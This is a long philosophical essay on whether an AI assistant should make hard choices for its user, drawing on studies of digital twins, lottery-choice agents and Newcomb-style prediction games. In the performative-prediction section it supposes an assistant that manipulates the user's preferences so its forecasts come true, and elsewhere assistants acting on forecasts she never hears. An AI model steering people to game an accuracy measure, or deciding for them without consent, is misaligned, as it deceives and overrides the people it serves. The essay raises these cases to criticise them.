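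Chang and colleagues have begun to build systems of this sort. The Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project that uses simplified models. In recruitment, the software would flag candidates who are on a par and ask the hiring committee which values matter most. The team is also prototyping an app that takes a person through a hard choice and asks what she might commit to. The project description gives no evidence that such software can identify hard choices reliably.

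In Cherwell, Chang compares a machine that settles hard choices to well-meaning parents who pick their child's career, spouse and city. Even if none of the picks is bad, a child who always accepts them becomes the person the parents wanted. The comparison is closer for an assistant that applies somebody else's ranking than for one that correctly forecasts Ana's own choices. But a child whose parents always picked what the child would have chosen would still have had little practice at deciding what to stand for.

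Wang objects that a person cannot always take over. A self-driving car that returned every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous, and people have long accepted ordinary software that doesn't recognise hard choices. These objections are weak for a job offer with a deadline on Friday. They are stronger for dinner, since Chang thinks that desserts, haircuts and toasters can be on a par too. An assistant that asked about every such choice would be exhausting, and most people would be content to drift with such choices.

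To return the right choices, the assistant also needs a test for hardness, and its own confidence is the wrong test. Wang points out that a model may split its prediction evenly because it lacks data or because the options are equally good. A model can also be confident about a hard choice, and that error matters more for Ana. Asking only when confidence is low works for risotto, where the aim is to find out what she wants. But if the assistant is 99% sure that she will choose the hospital after a week of agonising, it won't ask under the same rule, and she never has the week in which she would have made up her mind.

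## How well models predict what an individual will choose

The examples about Ana used invented figures, 95% and 99%, for how sure her assistant was of her choices. The third premise of the replacement argument is that a model can identify a person's preferences at least as reliably as the person's own choice would. Researchers can test part of this premise by comparing a model's predictions with what people later say or do. The results depend heavily on which kind of accuracy the researchers measure.

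### Averages, differences and individuals

Suppose five pharmacists rate from 0 to 10 how likely they would be to apply for a post in the capital, and three models predict their ratings.

| Pharmacist | Real answer | Model A: same for everyone | Model B: shuffled | Model C: too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Carla | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| David | 6 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
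| Eva | 8 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Model A gets the average exactly right but contains no information about how the pharmacists differ. Model B produces the right set of answers but assigns most of them to the wrong people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) points out that randomly shuffling a model's answers among the people it simulates would leave the overall distribution unchanged while destroying all information about individuals. Model C gets the average and every answer wrong, but it ranks the five pharmacists correctly, and anyone who discovered the two-point error could correct it.

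An employer who wants to know how many people will apply needs predictions that are accurate on average, and a recruiter deciding whom to phone first needs them to rank people in the right order. Ana's assistant has to predict Ana's own answer correctly.

Models are already good at predicting how a population's survey answers will be distributed. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the answers to new questions so closely that changing about 3% of the simulated answers would have reproduced the real distribution. The paper's own system, which uses no interviews with individuals, needed changes to about 5%.

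### Digital twins of 1,784 people

In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested predictions about individuals by building digital twins of 1,784 Americans. They built each twin by giving a language model that person's answers to about 500 questions on demographics, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The people and their twins then answered the same questions in 19 further studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone would be to apply for a particular job or share a particular article.

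The researchers scored accuracy as 1 minus the gap between the person's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the scale. If Ana answers 2 out of 10 and her twin answers 5, the twin scores 0.7. On average the twins scored 0.748. But the same model scored 0.746 when it had only 14 demographic facts about each person, and 0.734 when it had no personal information at all. Random answers scored 0.629. The model therefore achieved almost nine tenths of the twins' advantage over random answers without any information about the person.

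This measure gives overly high scores to models that make safe predictions. Among the five pharmacists, model A would score 0.84 by giving everyone the same answer, while model C would score only 0.80.

Peng and colleagues also measured, for each outcome, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. The correlations were weak, averaging 0.197, but the personal data did improve them. On a measure of feeling a lack of control, the full data made the twins much better at telling people apart, raising the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555. The twins became hardly any better at giving people's exact answers, as accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

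The main results come from GPT-4.1, which newer models have long overtaken, but a better model might not help much. The researchers tried several others, including GPT-5, and GPT-4.1 did best overall. They also trained a conventional statistical model on other participants' real answers to each question, which the twins did not have. Even with 650 participants to learn from, this model's average correlation stayed below 0.29. The 500 answers may not contain enough information about how someone will react to something new. Wang and colleagues used the same set of twins to reconstruct 12 behavioural studies. They also found that newer models and richer personal data improved some results but did not reliably reduce the number of human answers researchers need.

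Peng and colleagues describe five distortions in the twins. Their answers vary too little, they rely on demographic stereotypes, and they are more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views. They are also more favourable to humanity and technology than real people are, and more rational and better informed. The twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm, for example, than the people they modelled, so an assistant with the same bias towards technology might overestimate how many decisions Ana wants to leave to it. The twins' answers also correlated particularly weakly with people's answers to political questions, so a model may predict her vote for mayor poorly.

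### Two hours of conversation

An older study gave a more favourable result. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and views on society. A language model then used the transcripts to predict each person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), the model reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later.

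The researchers have since repeated the test with Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September 2026. They counted how often a prediction exactly matched the person's answer.

| Basis of the prediction | Matching answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
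| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Dividing 72.8 by 79.5 gives a relative accuracy of 92%, but giving everyone the most common answer already achieves 75% on the same scale. A fairer comparison measures improvement over that baseline. With the interviews and surveys, the model closed about two thirds of the gap between the baseline and people's own consistency, still much more than the twins did.

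Part of the contrast comes from how the two studies measured success. Peng and colleagues note that the original interview study calculated correlations across questions for each person, whereas they calculated them across people for each question. Nearly everyone agrees more strongly that they are considerate than that they are rude, so a model can achieve a high correlation across Ana's answers without any information specific to her. The questions also differed. The General Social Survey asks about matters such as religion, family and politics, which people talk about in a long interview. The interview researchers removed questions that overlapped with the interview, but a model can still infer a good deal about someone's views on religion from her life story. It may be able to infer little about how she will judge an unfamiliar advertisement.

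Park and colleagues also had people play five economic games for real money, including one in which a player decides how much of a sum to share. Adding interviews and surveys to demographic facts did not improve the model's predictions, and the average error was 0.29 with them and 0.27 without. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by an average of 0.21. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) mentions a similar finding from Psych-201, a benchmark of human behaviour on which giving an ordinary chat model a persona did not improve its predictions about individuals. The game results matter more for the replacement argument than the survey answers do, because the players had to make choices and accept the consequences. But five games are a small sample, and none resembles choosing a job.

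In the games, the simulations' choices were closer than real people's to those that earn the most money. Someone who shares money with a stranger has not necessarily made a mistake, and an assistant that kept the money for her would misrepresent what she wants. Extra rationality can still help in other cases, since it would have saved Ana from the walnuts.

### How often people repeat themselves

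People's consistency varies with the question. Participants in Johansson and colleagues' photograph experiment picked the same face again 93.3% of the time when nobody had switched the pictures, well above the 79.5% for survey answers. A model could predict a person's choices more accurately than the person's own earlier choices do, so these figures are not the highest score a model could achieve.

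Suppose Ana has a settled preference for the hospital job, but one time in ten she names the other one because of a bad mood or a slip. If researchers ask her twice, her answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A model that always predicted the job she prefers would match her answers 90% of the time. It would also be right about her preference every time, while her own answers would be right only 90% of the time. So a model could in principle identify a person's preference more reliably than the person's choice does.

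However, researchers would see the same 82% if Ana had no settled preference and decided afresh each time, with a strong tendency to choose the hospital. In that case there would be no stable preference behind her answers for a model to get right. She might also have changed her mind between the two interviews, in which case her latest answer is correct and a model built on older data is out of date. Researchers cannot tell which explanation is true from the rate of agreement alone, so a high score would not prove that a model had found a preference.

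Current models are not yet accurate enough for this to matter much. Park and colleagues got their highest accuracy on the survey, 75.2%, by training an open-weight model on other participants' answers to the same questions. For questions like these, Ana's own answers from two weeks ago are still better evidence than the best simulation of her.

### Showing or telling

Ana can tell her assistant what she wants or let it observe what she chooses. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared these two approaches. The 267 participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them, and then made 13 new choices themselves. Two AI agents, both using Claude Opus 4.5, predicted the new choices, one from the earlier choices and the other from the written instructions.

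The agent with the past choices was right 74% of the time and the one with the instructions 71%. Two well-selected past choices were enough to match the instructions. But an agent with no information about the person was right 65% of the time, and random guessing would have been right half the time. The 74% also includes easy questions, where one lottery was plainly better and the agent was right 99% of the time. On the hard questions, it picked the right lottery for its owner 69% of the time. A standard economic model of risk-taking, fitted to the same 13 choices, did as well as the AI, with 75% overall.

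The instructions did worse mainly because most people had trouble putting their preferences into words. When Claude wrote instructions based on a participant's 13 choices, an agent that followed them was right 73% of the time. Claude's instructions were over six times as long as the participants' own and referred much more often to expected value.

People whose choices showed a particular kind of reversal were harder to predict. Suppose someone prefers a guaranteed $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but also prefers a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, which should not change her preference under the usual theory of choice under risk. For each such reversal in a participant's early choices, accuracy was 2.6 percentage points lower for the agent that used choices and 4.1 points lower for the agent that used instructions. Ellis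 and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which their choices express better than their words do.

Participants also had to choose which of the two agents should act for them. Among those for whom one agent was more accurate, 56% picked it, which is not significantly better than chance. Ana's confidence in her assistant may therefore be a poor indicator of how well it predicts her.

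A person's words and choices can also point in different directions. The two Claude agents made different predictions in a quarter of cases. When agents had both kinds of information, those running on Claude followed the written instructions in 67% of these conflicts, while those running on GPT-5.4 did so in only 49% of the corresponding conflicts. If Ana says she wants a quieter life but keeps applying for demanding jobs, what her assistant does may depend on which company's model she uses, and neither model's behavior establishes which of the two she really prefers.

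Lotteries are an easy test in some ways, because all the odds and prizes are visible and the past choices closely resemble the new ones. Ana's assistant can learn from hundreds of her dinner choices, so it may be more accurate about food than any of these agents were about lotteries. But it has data on perhaps two of her job choices, so it is likely to be most accurate about the decisions where she has the least to lose.

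### Misreading the menu

An assistant with the right preferences can still choose badly if it misunderstands the options. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) model an AI that replaces the real menu with its own interpretation, then picks the option it ranks highest in that interpretation. They ask what an observer could learn from its choices.

Their weakest assumption, monotonicity, is that adding options to the real menu never removes any from the interpreted menu. An assistant that interpreted every menu as offering only risotto would satisfy this. It would please Ana whenever the kitchen had risotto, but nobody could tell from its orders how it ranked lamb and soup. Its picks could therefore match hers for years even if it ranked the dishes differently.

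A stronger condition, double monotonicity, also requires that if one interpreted menu contains another, the same is true of the real menus. Kops and Tsakas prove that the assistant can then err only by mixing up the options in a fixed way. Suppose it ranks risotto above lamb and lamb above soup, exactly as Ana does, but mistakes risotto for lamb, lamb for soup and soup for risotto. If the menu offers risotto and lamb, the assistant interprets it as lamb and soup and orders lamb. If the menu offers lamb and soup, it orders risotto, which isn't available.

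At least an observer can now work out what has gone wrong. Single-dish menus show each mix-up, and two-dish menus show the assistant's ranking, which Ana can compare with her own. Double monotonicity makes this check possible but does not guarantee that the rankings will match.

Kops and Tsakas also exclude mix-ups by requiring idempotence, which means that interpreting an already interpreted menu changes nothing. The confused assistant fails this test because it interprets risotto as lamb and would then interpret that lamb as soup. If both conditions hold, the interpreted menu is always the real one, and the AI's choices satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference. An AI that also shares Ana's ranking will then pick her favourite from every menu. The proofs assume that the observer sees a pick from every possible menu. Collecting all these picks would be exhausting for a person but is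 feasible with software, at least when there are few options.

### Making a prediction come true

Sharadin points out in *Predicting and Preferring* that one can make an inaccurate prediction accurate by changing either the prediction or the world. Unlike a weather forecast, a prediction about a person can influence what it predicts. When recommendation software predicts that someone will like a kind of song, it plays her more of it, and people tend to grow fonder of what they encounter often. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction.

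An assistant can become more accurate by changing what a person chooses. Suppose Ana would choose lamb one evening in four and mushroom risotto on the others. An assistant that always predicts risotto is right 75% of the time. If it also shows her mushroom recipes every day and puts lamb at the bottom of each menu, she may come to choose lamb only one evening in twenty. The assistant is then right 95% of the time, although it has learned nothing about her. Training that rewards only accuracy would reward this improvement as much as one that came from learning her tastes.

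Sharadin's main concern is software that predicts what patients want. In one of his examples, a doctor's software predicts that a patient would prefer radiation to surgery, but the patient says the opposite. The doctor then shows the patient gruesome pictures of surgical mishaps, because the patient's answer lowers the software's accuracy score. Sharadin accepts that predictions will sometimes affect preferences, since telling people what they prefer can change what they prefer. He objects to changing preferences as a means to accuracy, and he found no method in the technical literature for showing that a model has no incentive to do this.

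The experiments on twins and lotteries largely avoid the problem. Peng and colleagues ran each study on the people before running it on the twins. Ellis and Huang did not tell participants that their later choices would be used to score the agents, so they had no reason to choose in line with their own instructions. Ana's assistant talks to her every day, so her choices are not separated from its predictions in this way.

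If the assistant acts without asking, it also loses the evidence needed to check its predictions. Ana never says which job she would have taken, and, as with the switched photographs, her later contentment is weak evidence that the prediction was right. The assistant's developers could fairly measure its accuracy about dinner by having it make no suggestions on a random sample of evenings and letting her order for herself. They can't do the same for the two jobs, because she will receive these offers only once.

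## Deciding what to do and predicting what one will do

Suppose all three premises of the replacement argument are true. Ana cares only about getting the job she prefers, she already prefers one of the two, and the assistant knows which. This time it only tells her that there is a 95% chance she will take the hospital job, and doesn't accept either job for her. Her mother can easily use this forecast, for instance by clearing out the spare room. But Ana has to answer both employers by Friday, and it is less clear how she can use it. If she could treat the forecast as her answer, she would no longer need to decide.

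### Choices that other people foresee

Ana's mother may be sure that Ana will come home while Ana is still deciding. If her mother is right, Ana has still chosen. Her mother's confidence is based on what she knows about Ana's reasons, and it doesn't cause the choice. If Ana had cared more about money, her mother would have expected something else. Compatibilists, who hold that people can be free even if earlier causes determine everything they do, make the same point more generally. They say a choice is free if it comes from the person's own reasons in the right way, and a good forecast depends on those same reasons. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), quotes Kant's related claim that we could still call a man free even if we could predict his conduct as surely as an eclipse.

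According to an old objection, if a God who cannot be wrong believed a thousand years ago that Ana would take the hospital job, it seems that she cannot turn it down. Nothing she does on Friday can change what God believed, and the belief cannot be false. A common reply is that God held the belief because of what Ana was going to do, and would have held a different one if she had been going to refuse. Philosophers still dispute whether this reply succeeds, since it seems to give Ana some power over the past. Her assistant's forecast doesn't raise this problem, because it can be wrong. Someone who thinks determinism rules out freedom may worry about whatever makes Ana so predictable, but the forecast gives them no further reason to worry.

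### Betting on one's own dinner

Some philosophers think that Ana cannot use such a forecast while she is deciding, or even have one of her own. Wolfgang Spohn argued for this in 1977, and Isaac Levi gave the thesis its slogan, that deliberation crowds out prediction. On this view, a person deciding what to do should not assign any probabilities to her options. Other people may assign them, and so may she when she is not deciding.

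The first argument for the thesis depends on a link between belief and betting. If Ana will pay up to 45 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and would sell the ticket for anything more, her betting rate for rain is 0.45. The rate is the price divided by the prize, so it should stay the same if both double. Many theorists identify this rate with her probability for rain.

When Ana bets on her own choice, she can decide whether she wins. Suppose she would normally order the risotto, which she values at $4 more than the lamb. Someone offers her a ticket that costs $10 and pays $15 if she orders the lamb. She should buy it and order the lamb, because she gains $5 on the ticket and loses only $4 on the dinner. But she should refuse a ticket that costs $4 and pays $6, because the $2 gain wouldn't cover that loss. The price is two thirds of the prize in both cases, so if these were bets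 on rain, she should accept both or refuse both. Spohn concluded that a person's willingness to bet on her own act depends on the size of the gain and not on the odds. Ana therefore has no betting rate for ordering the lamb. If probabilities are betting rates, she has no probability for it either.

Levi argues from the option Ana prefers. Suppose the ticket pays $10 if she orders the risotto, and she decides about the ticket and the dinner together. Even at a price of $9.99, she does best to buy the ticket and order the risotto, which leaves her a cent better off than ordering the risotto without the ticket. Her fair price is therefore $10 and her betting rate is 1, which amounts to certainty that she will order the risotto. But Levi holds that if she is certain she won't order the lamb, it is no longer an option for her, and a principle of choosing the better dish then has nothing to rule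 out. To keep such principles useful, he says, she should not assign probabilities to what she will order.

Rabinowicz objects that both arguments assume Ana will follow through. If she buys the lamb ticket and then orders the risotto, she could lose $10. Her willingness to buy a ticket *and* order the risotto doesn't show that she would buy the ticket considered alone. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be happy to change lanes and accelerate, but he won't want to accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answers that a person who is deciding treats the whole combination as something she can simply do. If Ana doubts that she will do it, she is predicting her behaviour and has stopped deliberating.

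Even if Levi is right about the bets, his thesis doesn't follow. Rabinowicz accepts that a person who is deliberating has no betting rates for her options, since the offer of a bet can change what she is likely to do. He concludes that probabilities are not always betting rates. Hájek gives an example in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night. If he had a million-dollar bet on it, he would be much less confident, because he can picture himself pounding the pillow at five in the morning. The bet would change the probability it was meant to measure, just as a thermometer that heated the water would change the temperature, but this doesn't show that there was no probability to measure.

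### What the number is for

Spohn's other argument is simpler, and Levi endorses it too. In deciding about the hospital job, Ana considers what might happen if she took it, how likely each result would be, and how good or bad it would be:

EU(job) = Σ P(s | job) × u(job, s),

where the sum runs over the possible results s. The probability that she will take the job doesn't appear in this formula. Whether that probability is 10% or 95%, the job is equally good for her. Levi allows that she could have such a probability without contradiction, but he calls it "a useless epiphenomenon" as far as her deliberation is concerned.

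Rabinowicz replies that uselessness is no reason to give up a belief. If Ana thought last week that she would probably take the job, starting to deliberate gives her no evidence against this. Estimating how likely she is to choose each option can also save her effort, since she need not spend an evening considering an unattractive option that she will almost certainly reject. It can also help explain why some decisions never settle. In one well-known story, a man must choose between two cities, knowing that Death has predicted which one he will choose and is waiting there. The more he leans towards Damascus, the more reason he has to think that Death is in Damascus, so he starts leaning towards Aleppo, and then the same thing happens in reverse.

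Hájek adds that some theorists model all deliberation as a series of changes in such probabilities. In his own example, which is close to Ana's situation, someone is choosing between jobs at two universities when one dean raises the salary by $10,000. It seems natural for her to think she is now more likely to take that job, even though she is still deciding.

These replies show that Ana can have a probability for her own choice, but not that she can decide by consulting it. The dean's money makes the job better, which makes her more likely to take it, but the higher probability doesn't make the job better still. James Joyce, another critic of Levi's thesis, says that reasoning of the form "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always fallacious. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* quotes him and replies that a forecast can sometimes be a reason, for instance for someone who enjoys proving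 forecasts wrong.

Ana can also use the 95% indirectly. If the assistant has an accurate model of her preferences, its forecast is evidence that she would be happier with the hospital job, as a good friend's advice might be. By the third premise, it may be excellent evidence. But she still has to accept it as a reason and say yes to the hospital, and in doing so she decides. The forecast can reduce a week of deliberation to a minute without deciding for her, though a defender of the replacement argument may think that last minute has little value.

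### Marathons and lotteries

Choosing between wines or dinners may be too easy a test. *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova's reply to Hájek, uses an example from Berislav Marušić in which a woman considers training for a marathon. She has kept only 30% of her past exercise resolutions. In a second version, she always keeps them, but the race admits runners by lottery, and she has a 30% chance of getting in. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on her running the race in both cases.

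Vavova thinks the runner should treat the two cases differently, because she can't decide to win the lottery but can decide to keep training. If she simply bets against herself in both, she treats something that is up to her as if it were not. That is a mistake about the facts, and it may also cause her to fail. But Vavova doesn't think the runner should ignore her record. A smoker who doesn't know how hard it is to quit may try it alone in a stressful month instead of arranging support. So Vavova says deliberation complicates prediction, which is a weaker claim than Levi's.

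She is less sure what the runner should believe about her chances. One of her suggestions is that the runner could accept the 30% figure and still be more than 30% confident, because the training is up to her. This is hard to defend, because the runner's earlier resolutions were also up to her, and she kept 30% of them. Any benefit of having control would already be included in that figure.

The practical part of Vavova's argument is stronger, and it counts against an assistant that acts on its forecasts. Suppose Ana wants to take a demanding two-year course in hospital pharmacy. Because she has finished only 30% of the courses she started, the assistant doesn't send her application. It may be right that she would probably have dropped out, but it has reduced her chance of finishing from 30% to zero. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) similarly takes a middle position, rejecting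 a blanket ban on using self-prediction in deliberation but arguing that what a person would ideally do, if she were fully rational and strong-willed, still has some weight of its own. On this view, Ana's record may be a reason to study with a friend, but it doesn't cancel her reasons for taking the course.

### Will you have toast?

Liu and Price (2019) argue in *Heart of DARCness* that much of this dispute is about words. Hájek had complained that, on Levi's thesis, a person's probabilities vanish when she starts to deliberate and reappear when she stops, although beliefs should change only in response to evidence. Liu and Price reply that such gaps are common whenever thinking takes time. For example, a detective who is 75% sure that the butler did it might learn something new and need time to work out what it means. We could say that she is still 75% sure until she finishes, or that she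 has no settled degree of belief in the meantime. Both descriptions fit the same facts and differ only in what they count as a belief.

The word "agent" is also ambiguous. A phone could keep calculating how likely its owner is to order toast while she decides, so that the owner and phone together would have a probability for her choice throughout. Liu and Price don't count the phone as part of the agent, because it doesn't share responsibility for what she decides. By the same standard, Ana's assistant can forecast her choice all week without the forecast becoming her belief.

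Liu and Price think that one part of the thesis still holds after these clarifications, and they explain it with ideas from the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks you whether you believe it is raining, you normally think about the weather, not your own mind. Moran says that you likewise answer questions about what you are about to do by considering what is worth doing. In an example from Liu and Price, the owner of a guest house asks a guest at breakfast whether he will have toast, and whether he expects to order toast today. The guest answers the first question by making a decision. The second would make sense if it were about tomorrow, but he has no good way to answer it about today except by answering the first. He then knows what he will do because he has decided.

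Moran also claims that treating one's own decision as a fact to discover can be a way of evading it. Suppose the hospital calls on Friday to ask whether Ana is accepting the job, and she says that her assistant puts the chance at 95%. This may be true, but the hospital will have to ask again, because she has given a forecast instead of an answer. Such forecasts aren't always evasive. Unlike Ana, who can decide during the call, a smoker can't settle now whether she will have a cigarette at next month's party. She may be honest and sensible to say that she probably will, and the forecast may persuade her to stay at home.

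*Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) points out that even Joyce, a leading critic of Levi's thesis, holds that a rational person who is still deliberating may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do. So Joyce would let Ana set the 95% aside while she thinks about the jobs.

### When the forecast changes the choice

Announcing a forecast can also make it false. In 1960 the physicist and brain researcher Donald MacKay argued that a forecast can be true for an observer without the person it describes having to accept it. Suppose a scientist has a complete description of Ana's brain and deduces from it that she will take the hospital job. He may be right if he keeps this to himself. But if he tells her and she believes him, her brain changes and his deduction no longer applies. He could try to allow for the effect of telling her, but a forecast that assumes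 she will believe it may not hold if she doesn't, so she would not be mistaken to reject it.

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes an extreme case in which a machine predicts people's behaviour with 99% accuracy as long as they don't see its predictions. One test subject, Bob, always does the opposite of what anyone predicts. If the researchers show Bob the machine's forecast, either the forecast will be wrong or Bob will fail to defy it. The essay tentatively accepts that some forecasts are impossible even with full information about the person, but presents this as not very alarming, since in these cases the forecast affects the behaviour it predicts.

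Most people are less stubborn than Bob, and whether an assistant can tell them a correct forecast depends on how they react. Suppose it tells Ana that she will take the hospital job with probability p, and that after hearing this she takes it with probability f(p). The forecast is right only if p = f(p), which mathematicians call a fixed point. Say that Ana dislikes being predictable, and that

f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p.

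If the assistant says 90%, the probability that Ana takes the job is 18%. If it says 10%, the probability is 82%. A forecast p is correct if it equals the probability that results from announcing it, so p = 0.9 − 0.8p, which gives p = 0.5. An assistant that dealt with many people like Ana could find this by trial and error. If it first announced 90% and then each time announced the rate it had just observed, its forecasts would be 90%, 18%, 76%, 30%, 66% and so on, gradually approaching 50%.

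Other reactions give different results.

| How Ana reacts | f(p) | Correct announcements |
|---|---|---|
| She ignores the forecast | 0.9 for every p | 90% |
| She leans against it | 0.9 − 0.8p | 50% |
| She always defies it | 0 if p is at least 0.5, otherwise 1 | None |
| She always follows it | 1 if p is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0% and 100% |

If her reaction changes smoothly with p, there is always at least one correct announcement. When p is 0, f(p) can't be lower than p, and when p is 1, it can't be higher, so the two must be equal for some p from 0 to 1. The strict contrarian avoids this only because her behaviour jumps at 50%.

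A correct announcement may still be of little use, as when an assistant correctly tells Ana there is a 50% chance she will take the job. The last row is more worrying, because if Ana always follows the forecast, the assistant can announce either job with complete confidence and be right. Its accuracy is then no evidence that it knows anything about what she wants.

None of this prevents an assistant from accepting the job without telling her. It could act on the forecast she hasn't heard, which may be very accurate even if she is a contrarian. Developers who care only about accuracy therefore have a reason not to consult her.

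### Giving up a sure dollar

People can react to a forecast even if nobody tells them what it is. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four online studies with 1,305 participants. Three of the studies used a game with two boxes. Participants may take both boxes or only box B, and they learn that an AI system has already predicted their choice. Box A contains $1. Box B contains $3 if the system predicted that they would take only box B, and nothing if it predicted that they would take both. Participants don't know the prediction, and their choice can't change what is in the box.

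The game is a version of Newcomb's problem, which philosophers have argued about since the 1960s. Whatever box B contains, taking both boxes pays $1 more than taking only box B. But someone who treats her own choice as a sign of what the AI foresaw expects to find $3 in box B if she takes only that box, and nothing in it if she takes both.

In two of the studies, other participants played the same game but believed a random device had filled the box. A third study used imaginary situations instead of boxes. In one, a candidate has finished her interviews at a company that makes offers only to people it predicts will not interview elsewhere. The company has already decided whether to make her an offer, and she must now accept or decline an interview with a second firm.

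| Study | What people believed about the prediction | Gave up the sure gain |
|---|---|---|
| First | Random wheel | 26.0% |
| First | AI | 41.0% |
| Second | Random generator | 15.3% |
| Second | AI, no conversation | 45.0% |
| Second | AI, after a short chat | 42.0% |
| Third | No prediction | 10.6% |
| Third | AI | 26.7% |
| Third | Human expert | 36.6% |

Believing in an AI's prediction made a large difference, but some people gave up the dollar even when a wheel had filled the box. When Naito and Shirado combined the first two studies, facing the AI multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39. About 43% of the participants who faced the AI took only box B. Their choice would have reduced the group's average earnings by 10.7% if the box had always been full, because each of them gave up $1 out of a possible $4, and by 42.9% if it had always been empty.

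The human expert had a somewhat larger effect than the AI, so the effect isn't specific to AI. Some participants' comments suggested that they found predictions more acceptable from a human expert. However, the third study was hypothetical, and the size of the effect varied between the situations. If Ana cancelled an interview in the capital because she thought the hospital's software had predicted her loyalty, she would lose a chance at one job without improving her chances of getting the other.

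It is less clear why people do this. In the second study, participants thought on average that the AI would be right about 62% of the time, although nobody had told them how accurate it was. At that accuracy, even someone who treats her choice as a sign of the prediction should take both boxes, because she can expect $1.86 (0.62 × $3) from box B alone and $2.14 ($1 + 0.38 × $3) from both. By her reasoning, she should leave the dollar only if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. Some participants may have believed it was that accurate, but those who left the dollar did not rate the AI as significantly more accurate than did those who took it. Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups differed in whether they reasoned as if their action were tied to the prediction.

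The AI in these studies didn't predict anything. In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the results after each one. For half of them the AI always "predicted" that they would take only box B, and for the others it always "predicted" that they would take both. Its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds because people in the second group increasingly took both boxes. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. It could also be ordinary learning, since box B was always empty for that group, and anyone who noticed had a good reason to take the dollar. Still, 30.6% of the second group took only box B in the last round, after finding it empty in all four earlier rounds.

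## Who acts when the model's verdict is carried out?

The players in the box game all made a choice, even those who left a dollar behind because they thought an AI had predicted what they would do. Ana seems to make no choice if the assistant accepts the hospital job without telling her. A defender of the assistant can reply with the radical thesis that Buchanan attacked, that choosing is just having one's preferences take effect. Ana prefers the hospital job, and the assistant put that preference into effect. On this view she chose the job, and the assistant was only the means, like a pen she might have used to sign the contract.

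### Causes of the right kind

Donald Davidson's theory of action supports the thesis. In 1963 he argued that people's reasons cause their actions. Many philosophers at the time disagreed, because they thought causal claims rested on laws and induction, whereas we usually know why someone acted without relying on either. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) agrees that explaining an action by its reasons need not involve a law, but holds that the explanation can still identify a cause. Suppose Ana phones the hospital. She wants to ask about the job and to get news of a friend who works there. Either wish would justify the call. If she phoned only because of the job, Davidson saw no better way to explain the difference between the two wishes than to say that only the first caused the call.

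The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* describes the standard theory of action as explaining intentional action by the agent's mental states and events that cause it. In the theory's simplest version, an action is behaviour that a desire and a belief cause in the right way.

The words "in the right way" are hard to explain. Davidson imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement they would have justified, yet he didn't let go on purpose. Davidson never found a general way to exclude such cases. In his introduction to the essays, he admits that one of them contradicts "an optimistic footnote" in the first, where he had expected a full set of conditions to be found.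 He had also expected to explain intending to do something in simpler terms, but he came to think it was the more basic notion.

### The missing agent

David Velleman objected in *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992) that this theory describes states and movements but nobody who acts. A desire and a belief cause an intention, the intention causes a movement, and the person is only the place where these events happen. In one of his examples, a man meets an old friend to settle a small disagreement. The friend's remarks annoy him, his replies get sharper, and they part in anger. Later he realises that his grievances had hardened over several weeks into a resolve to end the friendship, and that this resolve had made his replies hurtful. His motives caused what he said, as the theory requires, but he may feel that the words came from his resentment rather than from him.

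*Agency and Alienation*, a reply to Velleman's paper, describes his problem as "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind". Velleman wanted to solve it without adding a soul, or a power to cause things that no events in the person could explain. He looked for a mental state that does what we expect the agent to do, which is to consider conflicting motives and side with one. An ordinary desire can't have this role, because a person can always step back from it and ask whether to act on it. He proposed the motive to act in accordance with reasons. Someone who asks whether to act on that motive is looking for reasons, so she is already relying on it.

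Velleman (2014) makes a similar claim in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, that action has a constitutive aim, something that makes for success in action as such. He also separates a reason why something happens from a reason for doing it. Parkinson's disease can be the reason why a man trembles without being a reason for him to tremble. Likewise, Ana's love of her home town may be the reason why she ends up working at the hospital, because the assistant found it in her messages, but it doesn't follow that she took the job for that reason.

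Velleman's remedy has a weakness. A person must have some concern for reasons to be an agent, but that general concern doesn't settle which of two motives she should side with. A desire to act for the *best* reasons would settle it, but people can act without that desire, as when they order a third drink and don't care whether they should.

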